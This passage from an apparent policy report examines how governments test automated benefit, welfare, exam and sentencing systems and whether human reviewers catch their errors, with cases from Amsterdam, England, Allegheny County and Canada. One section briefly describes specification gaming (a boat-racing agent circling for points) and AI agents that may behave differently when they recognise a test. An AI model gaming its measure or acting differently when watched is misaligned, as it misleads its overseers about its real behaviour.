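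Assessment would therefore have helped Michigan more than Australia. The Australian departments already had policy advice, legal advice, a calculation of the effect on debts and the results of a pilot, but nobody had to answer the objections in writing or show them to the ministers who approved the money. The benefits agency could require that its director receive every written objection along with the proposal, and a written reply from somebody whose budget does not depend on the savings.

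Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, enough to contain a warning about almost anything. Social Services' lawyer wrote only that averaged debts "may not" be consistent with the law. Mason's advice is more convincing evidence of foresight because it named the faulty step, the legal rule it broke and the likely result in court.

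A more serious problem is that systems become famous because they failed. Suppose a government runs 1,000 automated systems and 50 of them go badly wrong. An inquiry finds that somebody had objected in writing to 45 of the 50. If somebody had also objected to 380 of the 950 that worked, then only about 11% of the systems that drew objections (45 of 425) went badly wrong.

| | Went badly wrong | Worked | Share that went wrong |
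|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody objected in writing | 45 | 380 | 10.6% |
| Nobody objected | 5 | 570 | 0.9% |

In this invented example, an objection is well worth investigating, because failure is about 12 times as likely when there is one. But a government that stopped every project with an objection would lose more than eight good systems for each bad one it prevented. Nobody can work out the real figures from Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and MiDAS, because all three went wrong and the figures also depend on systems that worked.

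The selection of cases may also make officials look worse at listening than they are. If a ministry drops a plan after reading a lawyer's memo, there are no victims, and no inquiry publishes the memo. Quiet failures, where people lose money but neither appeal nor talk to a journalist, bias the record in the opposite direction. The benefits agency could begin to correct for both biases by recording the objections to every system it considers, including those it abandons and those that seem to work, and checking a few years later which objections were right.

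## Do tests before deployment predict behaviour in use?

Every written objection to a system is a prediction, and the benefits agency can check many of these predictions before launch. It can choose from four kinds of test, which differ in cost, in risk to recipients and in what the agency can learn from them.

In a backtest, the agency runs the system on old cases whose outcomes it knows. This takes days and nobody loses any money. A backtest could show that the software flags disabled recipients three times as often as others. But the files contain only the fraud that somebody investigated, which is the selective-labels problem from the bail study. Old files are also more complete than live data. If employers' records arrive six weeks late, they are already in the file by the time anyone tests on it.

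A shadow run, in which the system processes live cases but officials don't see its results, would expose the late records, because the system has to work with whatever has arrived that morning. To count the system's mistakes, investigators have to check some of the people it flagged and some it didn't. A shadow run can't show how recipients respond to a suspension, because it doesn't lead to any.

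A pilot puts the system to real use on a limited number of cases for a limited time. Australia's pilots of Robodebt showed how few people replied to its letters, which no test on old files could have revealed. But pilots are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose again that one in a thousand wrongly suspended recipients is evicted. A pilot with 20,000 recipients would wrongly suspend about 990 people, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would be evicted. If the pilot found no evictions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in a thousand, or about 150 evictions once the system covered everybody.

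In a randomised trial, such as the Colorado child-protection trial, chance decides which cases the system handles. This is the best way to find out what the system causes, because a recession or a new manager affects both groups of cases. But a trial can miss effects that spread between people. If a woman in the comparison group gives up her claim because her neighbour lost a benefit, the two groups look more alike and the harm looks smaller than it is. A trial also won't show what happens when tens of thousands of appeals arrive at once.

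### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each new application for welfare benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software to take over the caseworker's first review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an account by MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

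Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, less bias, and a higher share of investigations that were justified. It hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since people have to repay any benefit they weren't entitled to.

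Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its scores. They left out gender and nationality, and they removed age after an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates objected. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

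The first serious test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how city investigators rechecked the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city calculated the share of all applicants that the model had wrongly flagged. It calculated the same figure for its caseworkers, which few governments do. The model was biased against foreigners and men, and the caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals and women.

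The developers tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. This made the model less likely to treat facts associated with a foreign background as signs of trouble. In a new test, the difference by nationality almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city told the public, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, that the model judged applications better than city staff and treated most groups more equally.

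The city then piloted Smart Check for a few months in 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction.

| | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), non-Western nationals (almost twice as often), men (by 14%) |
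| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference by nationality; still men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women (by 22%) |

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, although some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The council agreed with him in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

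### A failed model or a successful test?

The pilot probably prevented a larger harm. If the city had relied on its earlier tests, it would have used the system on every applicant and sent more people to investigators for no clear benefit. That would have been reason enough to stop, whatever one thinks about the bias.

The earlier tests did worse, and one reason was visible in advance. More than half of the applications in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation in a population where half did, the same score would mean a chance of about 9% in a population where only 7% did. Lighthouse Reports consider the threshold too low and think the city could easily have raised it. They find the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting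 may have been fitted too closely to one set of applications, but nobody has established that.

According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot biased and ineffective. The two accounts can't both be right about the number of false positives, but on bias they may be describing the same uncertain result. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a rate about 22% higher for women. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 160 of the men and 196 of the women, that figure would be about 3%. A city that wants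 to detect such differences has to work out beforehand how many applications it needs.

It is also unclear whether the pilot properly compared the model with caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register describes an official checking applications that the model had labelled, and an official who has already seen the label doesn't give an independent opinion. In the best design, caseworkers would have judged all 1,600 applications without seeing the scores.

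Groot Wassink had required certainty that the model would not discriminate, which no test can provide. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really determine discrimination after it has happened. The caseworkers never had to meet Groot Wassink's requirement, and the city went back to using them even though its own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy because returning to caseworkers was also a decision.

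The advisory council had opposed the project since March 2022. It thought that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that did not depend on the pilot. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to other groups, such as women with a migration background. The city could also have learned from a 2020 study carried out there by a researcher named Goedhart. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports her conclusion that formulas for making algorithms fairer don't always deliver what they promise. These critics foresaw the kind of problem that appeared in the pilot, though none of them predicted that it would affect Dutch women.

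### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 applications in group A contain a serious error but only 10 in group B do. Suppose also that the software treats both groups alike, catching 80% of the errors and wrongly flagging 20% of the correct applications in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
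| Applications with an error | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong flags as a share of correct applications | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 20% | 69% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (Amsterdam's measure) | 10% | 18% |

Applicants who made no error are equally likely to be flagged in either group, which seems fair. But an investigator's visit is usually justified in group A, whereas in group B it usually wastes her time and frightens an innocent person.

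The agency could try to make the flags equally reliable in both groups. If it still caught 8 errors in group B, it would have to limit wrong flags there to 2, so that 20% of flags were wrong in each group. But a careful applicant in group A would then be nine times as likely to be investigated as one in group B (10 in 50, compared with 2 in 90).

The formula for the share of flags that are correct, *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), shows why. If two groups have the same *r* (share of errors caught) and the same *f* (share of correct applications wrongly flagged) but different base rates of error *p*, the share of flags that are correct must differ between them, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or never catches an error. The agency could equalise both *f* and the share of flags that are correct by catching a different share of the errors in each group. In this example, it would have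 to catch only about 4 of the 50 errors in group A and ignore others it could have found.

Amsterdam's first model showed the same conflict. Among applicants who didn't deserve investigation, it wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. Either group could have cited these figures as evidence of discrimination. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, but those rates also depend on officials' judgment of what deserved it.

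The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. After the reweighting, the gap in the reliability of flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at. Better data can reduce every kind of error at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstate the problem a little when they compare it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. But an agency still has to decide which measure matters most before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick the one on which its system does well.

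### England's exam grades in 2020

Amsterdam could check its model's flags by investigating people, but England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to test a system whose mistakes nobody could count. When the government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual asked teachers to propose a grade for each student and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to be optimistic, and their proposals would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

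Ofqual therefore used a statistical model, which the exam board Pearson sets out in a diagram, *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020). The model started with the school's past grades in the subject and adjusted them if the current students had stronger or weaker previous results. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. If the model predicted two As and six Bs for a chemistry class, the top two students got As and the next six got Bs. For very small classes, it gave more weight to the teachers' own grades because the statistics were unreliable.

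The regulator, Ofqual, tested the model on data from 2019, when students had taken real exams. Its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) says that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. At GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, it was this accurate in only 12 of 22 subjects. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group.

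However, nobody had collected teachers' rankings in 2019, so for the backtest Ofqual assumed that teachers would have put every student in exactly the right order. *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades?* (Gill, 2020) illustrates how much such an assumption can raise measured accuracy. Gill graded students on randomly selected questions worth about 20 marks from a single 100-mark GCSE maths paper. This shortened test gave 41% of students the same grade as their full exams. When Gill rearranged the students within each school into their true order, the figure rose to 75%. Ofqual's model had scored 73.5% in maths, also with students assumed to be in the right order, so Gill judged it about as accurate as one 20-mark test.

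Real teachers know much more about their students than a 20-mark test can show, so the model probably lost less than 34 percentage points when it had to rely on teachers' rankings. Ofqual had no way to measure the loss.

"Within one grade" is also a generous standard when a university place depends on the exact grade. In A-level computing, the model gave the right grade to 49% of students, even with perfect rankings. At that rate, only about one student in eight would get the right grade in all three of their subjects, assuming the errors were independent. Exams aren't perfectly reliable either, and Ofqual considered its model broadly as accurate as ordinary marking is consistent. But students who sit an exam can influence their grade. In 2020, a brilliant student at a school that had never produced an A* was unlikely to get one, and she could do nothing about it. If she got an A instead,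 a backtest would count that as a success, because it was within one grade.

About 39% of the A-level grades students received in August 2020 were lower than their teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the grading model after days of protest. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers the final grades, each of which was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

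The evidence is mixed on whether the model favoured the rich, as many critics claimed. In Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the reductions at A and A* were larger for better-off students, while at lower grades they were larger for poorer ones. The exception for very small classes helped schools with such classes, including many private schools. Teachers' grades had problems too. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that they were on average about half a grade higher than results in earlier years. The same evaluation, as covered by Tes, suggested a very small disadvantage, 0.06 of a grade, for students who qualified for free school meals.

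Nobody can settle which method was more accurate, because the exams that would have shown this never took place. A trial in 2019, with teachers ranking their students before the exams, would have tested whether such rankings were accurate, which Ofqual had to assume. Ofqual had no reason to run a trial before the pandemic, and it had only a few months once the pandemic began.

### Bias between the software and the caseworker

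When officials also make choices, even an accurate test of a model covers only part of what happens to an applicant. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An employer sends in a vacancy, and a caseworker turns it into search terms and filters. TalentClue, a commercial program, returns a list of candidates, and the caseworker chooses a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

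Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal, but an auditor who looked only at registrations and hires would have called the process fair.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
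| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |

American regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. In property and architecture, women made up 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but less than 15% of those shortlisted, so the gap widened after matching. Elsewhere, differences shrank at later stages. For example, age groups differed more in who was shortlisted than in who got a job.

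These figures show where some of the gaps are, but not what caused them. Barcelona Activa didn't record which search terms its caseworkers used and had no access to TalentClue's ranking method. The caseworkers could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. The audit also lacked data on skills and experience, so some of the differences may reflect qualifications. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data can't separate the effects of the software, the caseworkers and the mix of candidates.

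The gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although there was no record of anyone deliberately changing the process. The share of candidates who were shortlisted also halved in that period, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too. An audit would have found a serious problem in 2017 but only a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor such figures continuously. Her company, Eticas, makes its money by auditing algorithms, but the trend supports her conclusion.

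A benefits agency that tests only its software would miss the same kinds of change. It should compare groups after the software flags cases, after an official decides and after any appeal, and record what the official saw at each point.

### What changes after launch

A system can pass every test and still do worse a year later because the world has changed. Suppose 10% of the agency's honest recipients have irregular incomes, and the software wrongly flags 23% of them and 3% of everyone else, which gives the overall rate of 5%. If a recession doubles the share with irregular incomes, the overall rate rises to 7% with no change to the software. The agency would then wrongly suspend about 69,300 people instead of 49,500.

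People also adapt to the system. If organised fraudsters learn which answers avoid a flag, and the system catches 40% of fraud instead of 80%, about 7% of its flags will be right instead of 14%. A shadow run can't show this effect, because fraudsters don't adapt to a system that hasn't stopped any payments.

The system's own decisions can then distort the data that the agency uses to update it. Suppose 10% of recipients commit fraud in each of two districts. The software happens to send investigators to 200 people in the first district and 100 in the second, and they find 20 frauds and 10. If the agency retrains the software on those counts, the first district looks twice as bad and gets twice as many visits again the next year, and the new counts seem to confirm that it has more fraud. The agency can avoid this by comparing the share of visits that find fraud, which is the same in both districts,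 and by continuing to investigate some people at random.

Even when conditions stay the same, the measure of success may have been wrong from the start. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its stated measure without achieving the purpose behind it. In 2016, OpenAI trained software to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the software drove in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

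A test that used the same score would have rated this boat a success. The researchers noticed the problem because they watched it play. The agency could make a similar mistake if it judged its system by how few suspensions were reversed on appeal, because that number would also be low if the letters were so confusing that nobody appealed. The agency needs at least one measure that was not used to design the system, such as what investigators find when they visit a random sample of suspended people.

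Testing is harder still for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Bad results are therefore much more informative than good ones. If a model oversteps its limits when it may know it is being tested, there is little reason to expect it to behave better in use.

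## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

No test before launch will find every fault, so most governments rely on a person who can overrule the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but between them they call for a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers everything relevant to the case.

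All these policies assume that people can recognise a machine's mistakes. Green found no policy that required testing this assumption before launch, and he concludes that most research contradicts it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to jail people whom the software would have released.

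Green also argues that review makes bad systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, the risk tool, in sentencing because they could depart from its scores. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. Review also gives managers somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

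Whether review does harm in this way depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of the benefits agency's 49,500 false positives. If the agency would have launched the system anyway, the reviewers save 14,850 people from losing their income. If the director approved it only because she expected reviewers to catch nearly everything, her trust in them has led to 34,650 wrongful suspensions. Green's examples show officials and courts using review to defend a system, but not how often they would have dropped it without review.

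### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. An official makes an error of commission by confirming a suspension even though the file contains a good explanation, and an error of omission by ignoring an obvious overpayment because the software didn't flag it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

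Some experiments find a different problem, selective adherence, in which people accept advice that fits a stereotype and question advice that doesn't. In a series of Dutch studies, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no automation bias, as they were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they followed it more readily, whatever its source, when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

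Reviewers can also disagree with a system often without correcting its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. Participants followed the advice 55% of the time, whether the AI was fair or biased. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination.

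Reviewers can easily miss discrimination because it rarely shows in a single file. An official reading one plausible flag about a disabled claimant can't see that the software flags disabled people three times as often as others. Finding that disparity requires comparing how often each group is flagged, which is a statistician's job.

### Call workers who overruled a wrong score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-protection call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used records of 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and compare them with what the workers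 had done.

The workers noticed many cases in which the score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right, since the county later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, but in only 15% of the other investigated cases.

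Workers were less successful when the score was too high. A score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home produced a "mandatory" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. They did distinguish between correct and mistaken labels, but they still sent investigators to 57% of the families labelled by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label.

The benefits agency's main problem is scores that are too high. If its officials also confirmed 57% of wrong flags, about 28,200 honest people would lose their benefits. The comparison is rough, because a call worker may have heard something on the phone that justified a visit whatever the score, while nothing justifies suspending an honest person's benefits. The fault also usually changed the score only slightly. The "true" score was what the software would have displayed with the right data, so the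 study shows that people can catch faulty inputs. It is weaker evidence on whether they notice when the model itself is wrong about a child.

### Judges with aims of their own

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison. The overall rate of incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending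 fell.

Much of the judges' disagreement with the tool concerned young defendants, who have high risk scores because young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it. Counting every departure from the score as a mistake would make the judges look bad at predicting crime, when they were partly pursuing another aim. Some of their discretion was harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

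Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports more favourable results from another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, though racial bias persisted. In both studies, the recommendations changed judges' decisions.

A recommendation may change judges' decisions even when it gives them no new information. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges require no money bail from defendants at low or moderate predicted risk. Judges could already see these predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the timing of the change and the risk cutoff to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation alone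 increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation protecting judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that she had followed official advice.

At the benefits agency, that protection would work against recipients. An official may have to explain to an auditor why she cancelled a flag on a real fraudster, but nobody will ask her why she confirmed a flag on an honest recipient who never complains.

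### Why reviewers catch some errors and miss others

The Allegheny workers had information that did not come from the score. They had heard the caller, and they could open the county's records, where the family's correct history still appeared. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped, though they could not test it, and they wonder whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. An official at the benefits agency has no such advantage if she reads only the file the software has assembled. A phone call to the recipient would give her one, but she can't make many calls if she has nine minutes for each file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people depend more on the machine.

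Reviewers' authority to overrule the machine also matters, and it takes more than a legal right to disagree. The call workers left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, even though they needed a supervisor's consent to do so. Staff in other offices might be less patient. If officials can confirm a suspension with one click but need a form and a meeting to cancel it, they will mostly confirm it when they are tired.

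People also rely less on an algorithm after they have seen it repeat a mistake, but they first have to learn that it was a mistake. The official who confirmed the widow's suspension won't learn whether it was a mistake unless the widow appeals and the appeals office passes on the result.

Language models may make the reviewer's job harder. The tools in these studies mostly gave people a score or a short recommendation, but a language model can give them a finished letter with reasons. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that users find it increasingly hard to tell whether persuasive AI-generated text is correct, and that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. The Colorado social workers may be an exception, because they knew about the new allegation,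 which was not in the software's data.

### What counts as meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority addressed many of these conditions in guidance of July 2025. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). The consultation draft distinguished substantive review from symbolic review and had chapters on four subjects, each of which the benefits agency could turn into a question (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*).

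| Subject | A question for the agency |
|---|---|
| Human factors | Does the official have the time and training to form her own view? |
| Technology and design | Does her screen show the recipient's documents as prominently as the flag? |
| Process | Does she review the case before the money stops? |
| Governance | Who will check in a year whether reviewers still find errors? |

The authority has also begun to raise the same concern about systems that only choose whom to check. In an August 2025 letter, it urgently asked the minister responsible for the tax office for a plan to test the office's automated selection tools against the EU's limits on automated decisions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). That would include tools like the childcare benefits model, which left the final check to an official.

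An agency could answer every question in the table well and still have reviewers who miss most errors. It can find out by testing the reviewers.

### Planting errors

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they study how people use it, first in cheap experiments on laypeople and then with the officials who will use it. The most direct test is to hide files with known errors among the ones that officials review.

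The benefits agency might prepare 200 fictitious files in which the software has flagged an honest person. It should copy the errors from real cases, such as a job that ended six weeks before the employer's record arrived, or a shared address that a landlord's letter explains. The officials know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are fictitious. If they reject 120 of the 200 flags, they catch 60% of errors, plus or minus about seven percentage points. At that rate, 19,800 honest people would still lose their benefits.

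The test also needs files with proven fraud, because an official who rejected every flag would find every planted error. The table shows three teams reviewing all 57,500 of the system's flags.

| | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Honest people suspended | Fraudsters suspended | Suspensions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 0% | 0% | 49,500 | 8,000 | 14% |
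| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 24,750 | 4,000 | 14% |
| Read carefully | 80% | 10% | 9,900 | 7,200 | 42% |

The coin-tossers' suspensions are no more reliable than the software's, even though they reject half of all flags. Green notes that some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The coin-tossers would easily pass that test. A low rate of disagreement is more informative here than a high one. If officials reject only one flag in five, they cancel 11,500 suspensions, and even if all of those were wrong, at least 38,000 honest people still lose their money.

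A few variations on the test would show the agency why its reviewers fail. It could give half of the officials the same files without the flag. If they suspend 15% of the honest people in those files, while officials who see the flag suspend 40%, the 25-point difference is due to automation bias. If both groups suspend 40%, the officials probably don't know the benefit rules well enough, and hiding the flag won't help. Putting different names on identical files would reveal selective adherence. The agency could also give some officials an hour per file instead of nine minutes, or ask officials to write down their own decision before they see the software's, which has improved results in some experiments.

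These tests will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because reviewers are likely to concentrate harder when they know somebody is checking. The agency should therefore keep planting a few errors every week after launch. This matters more if the software improves, because an official who has seen 300 correct flags in a row will not expect the next one to be wrong. The agency cannot plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of, so it also needs to hear from the people it suspends.

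### The people who never appeal

Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. The right helps only those who use it, and only after the decision has harmed them. A benefits recipient must get the decision letter, understand it and believe that she can win. She may be too ill to gather payslips, or fear that a complaint will make the agency look more closely at her family. If the sum is small, giving up can be sensible even when she is certain she is right.

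A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate. Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 of the more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The benefits agency could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose its officials sign every suspension, a tenth of the wrongly suspended people appeal, all of them win, and no fraudster appeals. The agency would reverse 4,950 of its 57,500 suspensions and could announce that more than 91% had stood, even though 86% were wrong. If it then sent out a more confusing letter and appeals halved, the share that stood would rise to almost 96% without any change to the software.

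The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of accuracy, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The share also depends on who hears the appeals. An appeals officer who sees the fraud flag at the top of the file may defer to it, as the first official did. The agency would get a more independent decision from someone who had not handled the case and who decided it before seeing the flag.

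The benefits agency could also avoid Robodebt's mistake of treating silence as agreement by continuing to pay until an official has spoken to the recipient or made a serious attempt to find her. To estimate how many mistaken suspensions are never appealed, it could thoroughly investigate a random sample of 400 suspended people who did not appeal. With the numbers above, about 340 of them would be honest.

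## Are assessments carried out, and do they change decisions?

Agencies have little reason to look for their own mistakes unless someone requires them to, so the case for assessing systems before deployment depends on whether agencies follow the rules and act on what they find. Canada and the United States both require assessments of some government systems. Their public records show roughly how many agencies comply, but contain much less evidence about whether the assessments have changed anything.

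### Canada's 409 systems

In November 2025 Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found few signs of completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, the scored questionnaires that a federal directive requires. It also cites a project at Western University in Ontario that found public government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%).

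The 12 assessments can't be compared with the 409 systems to judge whether departments follow the directive, because the two lists cover different tools and many systems in the register don't need an assessment. The directive applies to systems that contribute to a decision about a client, so it doesn't cover a chatbot for searching internal documents. About 44% of the systems were also still in development, and departments have until launch to publish their results.

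About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but officials also use internal tools to make decisions about people outside government, so this high share doesn't mean that the directive covers very few systems. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The benefits agency's fraud software would also count as internal, because only the agency's officials would see the flags.

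Measuring compliance requires working out which of the 409 systems the directive covers. Suppose 30 of them had published assessments. If the directive covered 40 systems, 75% would have complied, but if it covered 200, only 15% would have. The entries often describe officials' use of a system in too little detail to show whether the directive covers it.

Das and colleagues found that the register's entries mostly describe what a system can do and how much time it should save. They rarely explain how staff learn to use it, and many never mention that it could be wrong. About a quarter don't specify their data. The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry barely describes what an officer does with a flag, although a traveller's treatment may depend on that more than on the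 software.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register by name. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who searches for "Chinook" will not find it.

The study can't show that departments have failed to train their staff or test their systems, because it examined only what they wrote in the register. A department might have a thorough assessment in its files. That assessment would help the people affected by the system if it led to improvements, but they couldn't use it to challenge a decision.

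### The American deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which names 15 of them. Most of those 15 fit into five groups, with some overlap.

| Position soon after the deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|
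| Said they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA |
| Had gaps in their published records | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Changed systems from high-impact to not high-impact | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
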